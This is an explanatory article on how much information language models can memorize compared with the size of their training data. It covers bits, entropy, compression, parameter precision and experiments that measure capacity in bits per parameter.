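# Memorization capacity of language models compared with the size of their training data

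## Parameters, tokens, bits and code lengths

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called parameters, until the program predicts its training text well. For current models, that text runs to trillions of words. A model's memorization capacity is the largest number of bits of information about its training data that it can store through training. Researchers compare this capacity with the amount of information in the training data to find out how much of the text a model could store word for word, and how much of its skill must come from something else.

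Gigabytes of parameters can't be compared directly with trillions of words, so both have to be measured in a common unit. Information theory provides that unit, the bit, and most of the ideas below.

### Parameters and their precision

Training starts from random parameter values and changes them slightly at each of many steps to make the training text more probable under the model. The trained model contains no separate copy of the text, so whatever it retains from the text is stored in its parameters.

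A computer stores each parameter with a fixed number of binary digits (bits), and this number is the parameter's precision.

| Bits per parameter | Distinct bit patterns | Size of a model with 8 billion parameters | Common use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | about 4.3 billion | 32 GB | main copy of the parameters during training |
| 16 | 65,536 | 16 GB | training and running models |
| 8 | 256 | 8 GB | training and running models on recent chips |
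| 4 | 16 | 4 GB | running finished models |

In NVFP4, a 4-bit format from the chip maker NVIDIA, a stored value can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. To compensate, the format groups values into blocks of 16 and multiplies each block by a shared 8-bit scale factor, which raises the total storage to about 4.5 bits per value.

Engineers use the lowest precisions mainly for models that have finished training. Rounding a model's parameters to a lower precision is called quantization. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends 16 bits for models still in training, or 8 on chips that support it, and 4 bits for serving a finished model to many users. It gives the loss of quality at 2 bits as 5 to 10 percent.

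Training in 4 bits is newer. The name is slightly misleading because it describes the arithmetic, not how many bits each parameter has available while the model learns. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, NVIDIA (2025) trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, and it predicted held-out text almost as well as an 8-bit version. The main copy of the parameters stayed at 32 bits, and only the inputs to most of the large multiplications were in 4 bits. Some layers seem to need more than 4 bits even for the multiplications. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) put all the layers of an 8-billion-parameter model into 4 bits, and training broke down after 300 billion tokens. When they kept the last 15 percent of the network at 16 bits, training continued to a trillion tokens.

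### Tokens and next-token prediction

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens. Byte-pair encoding, a common method, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair until the list of tokens (the vocabulary) reaches a chosen size. Frequent words end up as one token and rare words as several. The splitting is reversible, so it loses no information.

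At each step the model takes the tokens so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of an existing text under the model is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each of its tokens, given the tokens before it.

### Bits and entropy

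Claude Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, proposed measuring information by the logarithm of the number of possibilities. When the logarithm is to base 2, the unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has two equally likely outcomes, so it carries log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A token drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048 carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so eleven yes-or-no questions, each halving the list of candidates, are enough to identify it. A string of 64 tokens drawn this way carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, train models on such strings to measure the models' capacity.

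Outcomes are rarely equally likely. For the general case Shannon defined entropy, the average information per outcome:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over all outcomes and p is the probability of each. Shannon works through a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 1.75 bits per letter, against 2 bits if all four were equally likely. A code that reaches this average writes A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111. Common letters get short codes, rare letters get long ones, and the average comes out below 2.

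Shannon estimated that the structure of English determines roughly half of what people write, counting only patterns up to about eight letters long. A uniform choice among 26 letters and a space would carry 4.75 bits per character, so his estimate leaves about 2.4. Counting longer patterns lowers the figure further, and a language model uses patterns much longer than eight letters.

The bits of a computer memory and the bits of information theory measure different things, but the first limit the second. A memory with N binary digits can be in 2ᴺ states, so it can hold at most N bits of information. A model's capacity therefore can't exceed its number of parameters times the number of bits used to store each one. For 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each, the limit is 128 billion bits.

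Experiments are needed to measure how close a model comes to its ceiling. File size is a poor guide, because an untrained model with random parameters takes up just as much memory but contains no information about any text. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) reports that gzip, a standard compression program, reduced the parameters of a 38-million-parameter model only to 92 percent of their original size. This doesn't show that the parameters are full of information about text, since random digits are also hard to compress.

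### Why a predictor is also a compressor

In general, as in Shannon's four-letter code, an outcome with probability p should take −log₂ p bits to encode. Suppose a model assigns the three tokens of a text, in turn, the probabilities 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4. Encoding them takes 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 bits. The probability of the whole text is 1/2 × 1/8 × 1/4 = 1/64, and −log₂ (1/64) is also 6. Without a model, three tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 would take 33 bits. A text's code length is the number of bits needed to encode it with the help of a model.

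Arithmetic coding can store a text in a file only a bit or two longer than the ideal code length, however long the text is. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and, at each token, narrows it to a slice whose width is proportional to that token's probability. It then writes a binary fraction that lies in the last slice. A decoder with the same model can recompute the slices and recover the tokens.

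Training a language model reduces its loss, the average of −log p over the tokens of the text, which is also the compressed size per token. Software usually reports the loss in natural logarithms, so dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it to bits. A loss of 2.0 is about 2.9 bits per token.

Losses per token are hard to compare between models with different tokenizers, because a tokenizer with a large vocabulary cuts the same text into fewer tokens, each harder to predict. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), a test that ranks models by how well they compress text, therefore divides the code length of a document by its original size in bytes. The tokenizer still affects this measure somewhat. When Delétang and colleagues compressed Wikipedia text, a model of 200,000 parameters did better with a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens than with single characters (19.3 percent of the original size instead of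 22.9), but a model of 38 million parameters did worse with the large vocabulary (9.0 percent instead of 6.4).

There is a catch in calling any of this compression. The decoder needs the model, so strictly, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) points out, the bits of the parameters belong in the total. Delétang and colleagues worked out both versions for one gigabyte of Wikipedia, counting 2 bytes (16 bits) per parameter:

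| Compressor | Compressed text alone | With the parameters included |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| Small model, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3% | 14,008.3% |

Chinchilla, a large model from Google DeepMind, predicts the text best, but using it for compression saves no disk space because the model takes up 140 times as much space as the text. A model's parameters take up the same space whether they help to compress one gigabyte or many thousands, so their share of the total becomes small when there is enough text. It makes sense to leave the parameters out when ranking models as predictors, as *Uncheatable Eval* does, but they must be counted when testing whether the model and the compressed text together are shorter than the original.

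### Kolmogorov complexity

Entropy describes a source, such as a coin or a random choice of tokens. A training set is one particular text, and nobody knows the true probabilities of the source that produced it. For single objects, mathematicians use Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints the object and then stops. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the example of ten thousand 1s in a row, which a one-line loop prints. The first million digits of π also have low complexity, because a short program computes them. The choice of programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant that does not depend on the object.

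When a known, computable random process generates the data, its entropy is roughly the average Kolmogorov complexity of the data. Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs to describe them all. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a complexity more than 10 bits below its own length.

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to search through all strings and print the first with a complexity above, say, a trillion bits. That short program would then describe the string in far fewer than a trillion bits, which is a contradiction.

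Compression still gives an upper bound on complexity. If gzip or a language model compresses a text to a certain number of bits, the text's complexity is at most that number plus the size of the decompressor. The bound can be very loose. An ordinary compressor detects no pattern in the digits of π and uses the full log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, for each. Shannon had already used this example, noting that no digits need to be sent if the receiver can build a second machine to compute them, though an engineer may choose to ignore this and treat the digits as random.

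Any estimate of the information in real training text is an upper limit, because a better predictor could lower it. Random text is an exception, since its information content can be calculated from the probabilities used to generate it.

### Memorization and generalization

A model can predict a text well because it has stored that text or because it has learned how texts of that kind are produced. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that asks for the value of 2¹⁰⁰ and includes the answer, 1267650600228229401496703205376. A model that later outputs these 31 digits may have memorized them, or it may have learned to multiply, in which case it could have produced the same digits without ever seeing the question in training.

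An arbitrary 31-digit number takes about 103 bits to store, and those bits don't help the model compute 2¹⁰¹ or 3⁵⁰. A procedure for multiplication also takes up room in the parameters, perhaps much more than 103 bits, but the model stores it once and can use it on every such problem. Storing the answer probably takes less space if the training data contains only one problem, but the procedure takes far less if the data contains millions of different ones.

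Code length alone does not show which of the two has happened. Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so stored passages may account for some of its 8.3 percent in the table above, but we can't tell how much from that figure. The evidence from recorded speech is clearer. Delétang and colleagues found that Chinchilla also compressed audio better than FLAC, a format designed for audio, although the model had trained on text. They think it possible but unlikely that the training data included a few recordings encoded as text on some website. Stored passages can hardly explain this result, which came from the model's ability to pick up the regularities of an unfamiliar sequence while reading it.

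In general, separating memorization from generalization requires a second estimate of how predictable a text is to a model that has not memorized it. Morris and colleagues use a reference model for this estimate and count only the additional bits that the trained model saves, which they call unintended memorization.

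## How much larger the training text is than the model

Comparisons between a model and its training text often start from file sizes. Morris and colleagues give the example of a version of Meta's Llama 3 that has 8 billion parameters and takes up about 32 GB. It learned from 15 trillion tokens, which they put at about 7 TB. On these figures the text is roughly 200 times larger than the model, although neither file size is quite the right one for the comparison.

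The 32 GB assumes 32 bits per parameter, and at the more usual 16 bits it would be 16 GB. The 7 TB is much too small for raw text, because it leaves less than half a byte per token. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so storing only the token numbers would take 17 bits each, or 32 TB for 15 trillion tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, gives an average of 3.94 characters per token for a sample of English. At one byte per character, the training text comes to about 59 TB, or 473 trillion bits. This is approximate, since 17 percent of the tokens are computer code and 8 percent come from other languages, where the average token length differs.

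### Counting the text in compressed bits

The raw size of the training text overstates how much a model would have to store to memorize it, because much of any text is predictable. A fairer measure is the text's code length under a good model, which is the number of tokens times the loss per token in bits.

Two published measurements for the 8-billion-parameter model both come to about 2.6 bits per token. *BitStack* (2024), a paper on shrinking models, reports a perplexity of 6.13 on a set of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token, so this is log₂ 6.13, or 2.6 bits. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) reports 0.66 bits per byte for the updated version, Llama 3.1 8B, which is also 2.6 bits per token at 3.94 bytes per token.

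The real training mix may be harder to predict than these test texts. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports a training loss of 2.36, or 3.4 bits per token, for a Llama-type model of the same size after 160 billion tokens, about a hundredth as many as Llama 3 was trained on. *LLMZip* (2023) tested an older model with 7 billion parameters, which needed 0.84 bits per character for a long extract from a book, or 3.3 bits per token at Llama 3's average token length. So 2.6 bits per token may be somewhat low, but the true figure is probably no more than a third higher.

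Compressed to 2.6 bits per token, 15 trillion tokens take up 39 trillion bits, or just under 5 TB. The 7 TB in Morris and colleagues' example is therefore a reasonable size for the compressed text, but not for the uncompressed text.

Larger models predict better. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, scored 0.542 bits per byte on a test set from the Pile, a public collection of mixed text. That is about 2.1 bits per token. DeepSeek's own V3 model scored 0.548 bits per byte.

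The table compares these two Llama models with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters that was trained on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Its text sizes are estimates based on DeepSeek-V3's 0.548 bits per byte and Llama's 3.94 bytes per token. The two capacity rows use experimental values of 3.6 bits per parameter for random text and 2 bits per parameter for facts.

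| Trillions of bits, except for the ratios | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw training text | 473 | 492 | 1,040 |
| Compressed training text | 39 | 33 | 71 |
| Parameters at 16 bits each | 0.128 | 6.5 | 25.6 |
| Capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter | 0.029 | 1.46 | 5.8 |
| Capacity at 2 bits per parameter | 0.016 | 0.81 | 3.2 |
| Raw text ÷ capacity at 3.6 bits | 16,400 | 340 | 180 |
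| Compressed text ÷ capacity at 3.6 bits | 1,350 | 23 | 12 |
| Compressed text ÷ capacity at 2 bits | 2,440 | 41 | 22 |

A ratio of thousands to one is about right for the smaller Llama model but about a hundred times too high for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the largest model. The two Llama models were trained on nearly the same amount of text, so their ratios differ almost entirely because of their parameter counts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on twice as much text as either, but it has four times as many parameters as the larger Llama model, so its ratio is lower still.

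The capacity rows are extrapolations from experiments on far smaller models, whereas the row for 16-bit parameters is a hard limit. For Llama 3 8B, the compressed text is 300 times larger than this limit. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it is less than 3 times larger, a small margin given how rough the estimates are.

However, the finished DeepSeek model doesn't use 16 bits per parameter. In the last stage of training, DeepSeek adapted most of the network to 4-bit storage. Judging by the dimensions in its report, this covers about 97 percent of the parameters. Including the rest, which are stored at higher precision, the whole model takes up around 7 trillion bits, and it can't hold more information than that. The compressed text is about ten times larger than this hard limit, and the comparison doesn't assume anything about measured capacity.

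### Which parameters to count

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its parameters belong to thousands of small subnetworks, called experts, and a routing mechanism sends each token through only a few of them. Of the 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion are active for any one token. If only the active parameters counted towards capacity, the ratio in the table would be about 400 instead of 12.

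For mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count seems to be a better measure of size here than the active count. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested open models of known size with 1,400 questions about facts that a model can't work out by reasoning, such as the year an institution was founded. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67 percent of the variation in scores, and active parameters explained 41 percent. This is a correlation, and it concerns facts, not passages of text. It fits how these models work, because an expert's parameters store information whether or not the current token passes through that expert.

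### Tokens per parameter

The ratio of compressed text to capacity is the product of two simpler ones:

(training tokens ÷ parameters) × (bits per token ÷ bits per parameter)

The second factor varies little. Good models need 2 to 3 bits per token, and measured capacity is 2 to 4 bits per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, the ratio is roughly equal to or slightly above the number of training tokens per parameter. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it is about two-thirds of that number.

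The training-set sizes of many models are public. The figures below come from developers' reports, including *K2-Horizon* (2026), the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) and *Kimi K2* (2025), and from a comparison in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 3.7B | Institute of Foundation Models, Abu Dhabi | 5.1 billion | 22 trillion | 4,350 |
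| Llama 3 8B | Meta | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,880 |
| K2-Horizon 32B | Institute of Foundation Models | 35 billion | 22 trillion | 630 |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 27 billion | 14 trillion | 520 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 235 billion | 36 trillion | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 284 billion | 32 trillion | 110 |
| GLM-4.5 | Zhipu AI | 355 billion | 23 trillion | 65 |
| Trinity Large | Arcee AI | 400 billion | 17 trillion | 43 |
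| K2-Horizon 375B | Institute of Foundation Models | 379 billion | 15.1 trillion | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 21 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 16 |

If Kimi K2 can memorize 3.6 bits per parameter, its compressed training text would be only about nine times as large as the model's capacity. In 2026 Kimi announced a successor, K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. K3 would need 58 trillion training tokens just to match DeepSeek-V4-Pro's number of tokens per parameter.

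The very high numbers at the top of the table reflect a commercial choice. For a fixed amount of computation, a developer can train a large model on less text or a small model on more, and some combination gives the lowest loss. Meta estimated that the optimum for its largest training run was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter, and chose a model of about that size. It deliberately trained its small models far past their optimum, because a small model is cheaper to run and the extra text still improves it.

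The best ratio of training tokens to parameters hardly changes as computation increases. In Meta's fit, the best number of tokens grows with computation to the power of 0.53. Since computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, the best number of tokens per parameter grows only with computation to the power of 0.06. A hundred times more computation would raise it by about a third. A developer who follows this rule would use tens of tokens per parameter for a model of any size.

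The counting argument fails for at least one well-known model. Microsoft and NVIDIA trained Megatron-Turing NLG, which has 530 billion parameters, on 270 billion tokens, or about half a token per parameter. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) gives its final loss on held-out text as 1.85, or 2.7 bits per token. At that rate, the training text compresses to about 0.7 trillion bits, while the model's capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter is 1.9 trillion. Even at 2 bits per parameter, the capacity is 1.1 trillion bits, so comparing the two sizes can't rule out that the model memorized its training text, though it doesn't show that it did.

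### The argument in exact form

A model whose parameters take up C bits can be in at most 2ᶜ states. If there are more possible training sets than states, then by the pigeonhole principle at least two training sets must lead to the same parameters, and no one can tell from the parameters alone which of the two the model learned from.

A memory of 3 bits has 8 states, and four coin tosses have 16 possible outcomes. Any scheme for recording the tosses in the memory and reading them back can be right for at most 8 of the 16 outcomes, so it fails at least half the time. In general, if a data set is a random choice among 2ᴴ equally likely possibilities and H is larger than the memory's capacity of C bits, the chance of recovering all of it is at most 2ᶜ ÷ 2ᴴ. When the memory is only 10 bits short, this chance is already below one in a thousand.

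This limits the storage of the whole data set. Partial storage needs a slightly different statement, which Morris and colleagues prove. They define the information that a trained model holds about its data as

H(data) − H(data | model)

where H is entropy and the second term is the uncertainty about the data that remains for someone who has the model. This difference is called mutual information, and it is symmetric, so it also equals H(model) − H(model | data). Entropy is never negative, so the difference can't exceed H(model), which in turn can't exceed C. Training also involves some randomness, such as the initial parameter values. Random choices of this kind make the model's entropy larger, but they don't help it store text, because whatever they contribute is subtracted again in H(model | data).

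Morris and colleagues also prove that, for training texts drawn independently of one another, the amounts a model has memorized about each text can't add up to more than this total. The proof covers unintended memorization, which is the part that a good general model of the language would not predict. Dividing capacity by the number of training tokens therefore gives an upper limit on the average unintended memorization per token. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that limit is 0.002 bits for Llama 3 8B, 0.09 for Llama 3.1 405B, and 0.17 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

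The theorem depends on how much information the data contain, and the 39 trillion bits are only an upper limit, which a better predictor could lower. For the text to fit in the small Llama model, though, that predictor would have to reduce the average from 2.6 bits per token to the 0.002 bits the model can hold, and no one expects that. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the average would have to fall from about 2.2 bits to 0.17. Recent progress has been much slower. On the Pile test set, DeepSeek's V3 model needed 10 percent fewer bits than V2, with nearly three times the parameters. It seems safe to say that the text exceeds the capacity of the largest models too, but the estimated ratio could easily be off by a factor of two.

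### Repeated text

Repetition is one reason for the uncertainty. The calculations above count every token at the full rate, but a second copy of a text adds almost no information. A 1,000-token article takes about 2,600 bits to encode the first time. An exact copy takes around 55 bits, which is enough to give the original's length and its position among 15 trillion tokens.

Developers remove many copies before training. Meta kept one version of the page at each web address, deleted near-identical documents, and removed lines that appeared more than six times in any batch of 30 million documents. A line can still appear up to six times in every batch, and quotations embedded in different documents can also remain.

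Text written by other models raises a similar problem. About 10 trillion tokens in the training data for *K2-Horizon* are synthetic, many of them rewritten from existing material. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes how DeepSeek filters out model-written text that adds little, including poor machine translations, and calls such text "implicit duplication". Storing its exact wording would still take up bits, so it isn't strictly duplicated. But it is likely to be easier to predict than human writing, and it contains fewer new facts than its length suggests.

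Developers also repeat some material on purpose. A training-token count includes these repeats, so a book used twice counts twice. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) reproduces Meta's data table for the first LLaMA model of 2023, which lists the number of passes over each source. Near the end of Llama 3's training, Meta gave extra weight to high-quality text in selected fields.

If half of all training tokens were repeats, the ratio for Llama 3 8B would fall from 1,350 to about 700, which is still very large. The ratio for DeepSeek-V4-Pro would fall from 12 to 6. With a better predictor and a slightly higher capacity per parameter, it could be 3 or 4.

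### Totals and single texts

A limit on the total a model can memorize doesn't determine how much it memorizes of any particular text. Llama 3 8B, with its average of 0.002 bits per token, could hold all of a small part of its training text and nothing about the rest. If it used its parameters for nothing else, its capacity of 29 billion bits would be enough to store 11 million 1,000-token articles word for word, at 2,600 bits each. Its training text is as long as 15 billion such articles. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training text is as long as 33 billion, and the model would have room for about 2.7 billion of them, or one in twelve.

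In practice a model needs much of its capacity for grammar, facts and everything else that helps it predict new text, so the actual numbers must be lower. Even a thousandth of the small model's capacity would hold 11,000 articles in full. We can't determine from a bit count whether the model has stored any given article.

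## Measuring capacity with random text

The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter used above comes from Morris and colleagues, who trained small language models on random tokens. They presented the work at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning under a slightly different title, *How much can language models memorize?*

The tokens are independent and all equally likely, so the text has no patterns to learn, and one sequence is no help in predicting another. Each token from a vocabulary of V costs log₂ V bits, and a data set of N sequences with S tokens each takes

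N × S × log₂ V

bits to write down. If a trained model encodes the data in fewer bits, the difference is information about these particular sequences that training stored in the parameters. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, checked this with 1,024 random sequences that were not in the training data. On those, their models saved less than 0.25 bits per sequence, out of 704.

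### Unintended memorization and capacity

Morris and colleagues also give an exact definition of unintended memorization, which leaves out the bits a model saves because it knows the language. For a text x, it is

H(x | reference model) − H(x | reference model and trained model)

where H is the length of the shortest description from which a decoder could recover x with the help of the listed models. Since H is a form of Kolmogorov complexity, they estimate it from code lengths. The first term becomes the code length under the reference model. For the second, they use whichever of the two models gives the text the higher probability.

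If a sentence takes 300 bits under the reference model and 180 under the trained model, its unintended memorization is 120 bits. If the sentence took 350 bits under the trained model, the decoder would use the reference model, and its unintended memorization would be zero. Morris and colleagues prove that, on average, this definition differs from the entropy-based one in the previous section by at most a constant that does not depend on the number of texts in the data set.

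For ordinary text, the measured amount of memorization depends on the reference model. If that model fails to predict common patterns of the language, those patterns count as memorized. Random text avoids this problem because the experimenters know the true distribution and can use it as the reference.

They define capacity as the largest amount of information that a model memorizes from any data set:

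Capacity(L) = max over X of mem(X, L(X))

Here X is the data, L is the learning algorithm and L(X) is the model it produces. Under this definition, capacity depends on the training procedure as well as the network. If the same network trains too briefly or with bad settings, its measured capacity is lower.

### The experiment

Morris and colleagues used the design of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is a transformer, like nearly all current language models. Their versions had 1 to 8 layers and about 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Each training sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits. They trained every model for a million steps, with 2,048 sequences per step. For each data set size, they repeated the training with five random seeds, which changed both the initial parameters and the data.

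After training, they computed the code length of the whole data set under the model and subtracted it from N × 704 bits. The difference includes information about sequences that the model has only partly memorized. For example, if the model gives each correct token in a sequence a probability of 1/32 instead of 1/2,048, each token takes 5 bits to encode instead of 11. The model would rarely reproduce the sequence correctly, but it has stored 6 × 64 = 384 bits of information about it.

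Even a model that has memorized every sequence perfectly can't save all 704 bits, because it has to predict the first tokens of a sequence before they identify which of the N stored sequences it is. This reduces the saving by about log₂ N bits. For 36,000 sequences, that is 15 bits, or 2 percent of the total.

The models memorized almost everything in small data sets, and the number of bits they stored grew with the amount of data. Once the data sets passed a certain size, that number stopped growing. Larger models reached this plateau at larger data set sizes and stored more bits. Morris and colleagues took the highest number of bits a model stored, across all data set sizes, as its capacity.

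The largest model with published figures at both precisions has 6.86 million parameters. With 16-bit parameters, it stored 25.1 million bits, or 3.65 bits per parameter. That is enough for about 35,650 complete sequences containing 2.3 million tokens, so storing each random token takes about three parameters. If the training data had a million sequences, the same total would average only 25 bits per sequence.

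The table shows six of the 16 published combinations of depth and width. Width is the number of values the network uses to represent each token.

| Layers | Width | Parameters | Bits stored (16-bit) | Bits per parameter (16-bit) | Bits per parameter (32-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 80,400 | 316,000 | 3.93 | 4.23 |
| 1 | 256 | 1.33 million | 3.83 million | 2.88 | 3.12 |
| 2 | 128 | 667,000 | 2.60 million | 3.89 | 3.99 |
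| 4 | 256 | 3.70 million | 13.0 million | 3.51 | 3.68 |
| 8 | 32 | 169,000 | 485,000 | 2.86 | 3.02 |
| 8 | 256 | 6.86 million | 25.1 million | 3.65 | 3.96 |

Capacity grows almost linearly with the number of parameters, with a slope of 3.64 bits per parameter. The mean capacity per parameter across the 16 models at 16-bit precision is slightly lower, at 3.51 bits, because it weights every model equally, while the slope depends mostly on the largest models.

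Individual models range from 2.86 to 3.94. The two lowest values come from models with extreme shapes, a wide one-layer network and a very narrow eight-layer network. The values show no clear trend with size. They rise with width among the eight-layer models but fall with width among the one-layer models.

The agreement between small and large models is surprising because their parameters are divided differently. The embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, holds about four-fifths of the parameters in the smallest model but 8 percent in the 6.86-million-parameter model. Morris and colleagues also varied the sequence length and vocabulary size, and the straight line still predicted the amount memorized with an average error below 2 percent.

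### The effect of precision

When Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with 32-bit parameters instead of 16-bit ones, mean capacity rose 9 percent, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. The share of the hard storage limit that the models used fell from 22 percent to 12 percent.

It doesn't follow that 4 bits per parameter would be enough to keep the whole 3.5. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, trained GPT-2-type models at five precisions on invented biographies with a known number of bits. The lowest precision was ternary, in which most parameters can take only three values (log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits). They compared each model's stored bits with those of a 16-bit model of the same size:

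| Precision | 2.5 million parameters | 10 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 98% | 94% | 93% | 75% |
| 4-bit | 89% | 69% | 58% | 32% |
| 3-bit | 66% | 47% | 32% | 50% |
| Ternary | 36% | 24% | 9% | 6% |

The number of biographies grew with the model, so a simple storage limit would give the same percentage in every column. Paudel and Sheshappanavar measured capacity throughout training to find out why the larger models did worse. The larger ternary models first stored many facts, then lost most of them when the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the parameters, stayed too long in a middle range. With a schedule that kept the learning rate high until the last tenth of training, the ternary model with 50 million parameters stored 4.3 times as much.

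Low precision seems to make this failure more likely, but it isn't the only cause, since one of the three 16-bit models with 50 million parameters failed in a similar way. The percentages in the table therefore reflect the training schedule as well as the precision. Small experiments can also mislead, since testing only the 2.5-million-parameter model would have suggested that a ternary model keeps about a third of its capacity at any size.

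### Why the result is a lower bound

Training may not reach the parameter values that store the most text, so an experiment shows only that a network can store at least a certain amount. Morris and colleagues call their figures lower bounds for this reason.

How much a model stores depends heavily on how many times it sees each sequence. A million steps with 2,048 sequences each make about two billion exposures, divided among the sequences in the data set. With 16,000 sequences, each gets 128,000 exposures. With 4 million, each gets 512, and with 8 million, 256. For those two largest data sets, the stored total ended about 18 and 45 percent below the plateau, and Morris and colleagues expect it would have kept rising with more training. The capacity estimate is the maximum over all data set sizes, so these unfinished runs don't lower it. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much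 Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, point out that a fixed number of steps can still distort conclusions about how storage changes as the data grow. They show the model every item at every step, up to 40,000 times.

Basareh and colleagues also tested how much training settings affect the size of the smallest network that can learn a given number of random associations. When they tuned only the learning rate and the number of items per step, the number of parameters needed, excluding the embedding table, grew faster than the number of associations. When they also tuned settings such as the schedule and weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values, the number of parameters needed grew more slowly than the number of associations. Their larger data sets gave 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter when all parameters were counted.

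Other experiments with random data have produced much lower figures. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained models on 100,000 random strings of 100 binary digits. Capacity again grew in proportion to the number of parameters, but it was only 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured 0.785 bits per parameter for very small transformers trained on random labels.

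Part of the difference in the binary-string experiment probably comes from how Nguyen and colleagues counted stored bits. They counted a string as 100 bits if the model predicted at least 90 percent of its digits correctly, and as zero otherwise. This ignored partial knowledge below the threshold and gave too much credit to strings just above it. They also made some strings far more frequent than others, to imitate natural data. In their longer runs, the most common string appeared about 4 million times and the rarest about 42 times. They note that the exact capacity may depend on the threshold, the sampling and the training settings.

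### Capacity of adapters

Tan and colleagues used random tokens to study fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller data set. A popular method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original parameters and trains only small corrections added to some of the model's weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, whose shared inner dimension is called the rank. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, a rank-1 correction has 2,000 trainable parameters and a rank-16 correction has 32,000. The corrections together are called an adapter, which people often publish as a separate file.

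The base model for the longest runs had 2.2 million parameters. Tan and colleagues first trained it on Wikipedia text and then trained either all of it or an adapter on random sequences of 704 bits. The results are in bits per trainable parameter, after different numbers of steps:

| What they trained | Trainable parameters | 16,000 steps | 64,000 steps | 256,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.62 | 3.95 |
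| LoRA on all layers, rank 16 | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on MLP layers, rank 5 | 38,000 | 2.61 | 2.89 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.42 | 2.76 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on attention layers, rank 8 | 37,000 | 1.35 | 1.75 | 2.03 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 1 | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.39 |

The value of 3.95 for the whole model is close to the mean of 3.83 that Morris and colleagues found at 32-bit precision. This agreement is good confirmation for small GPT-type models, because the two groups used different training schedules and one started from a model already trained on English.

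Training time also made a large difference. Measured capacity was 14 to 34 percent lower after 16,000 steps than after 256,000. The last doubling of training time still raised it by 2 to 7 percent, so even the final values are a little low.

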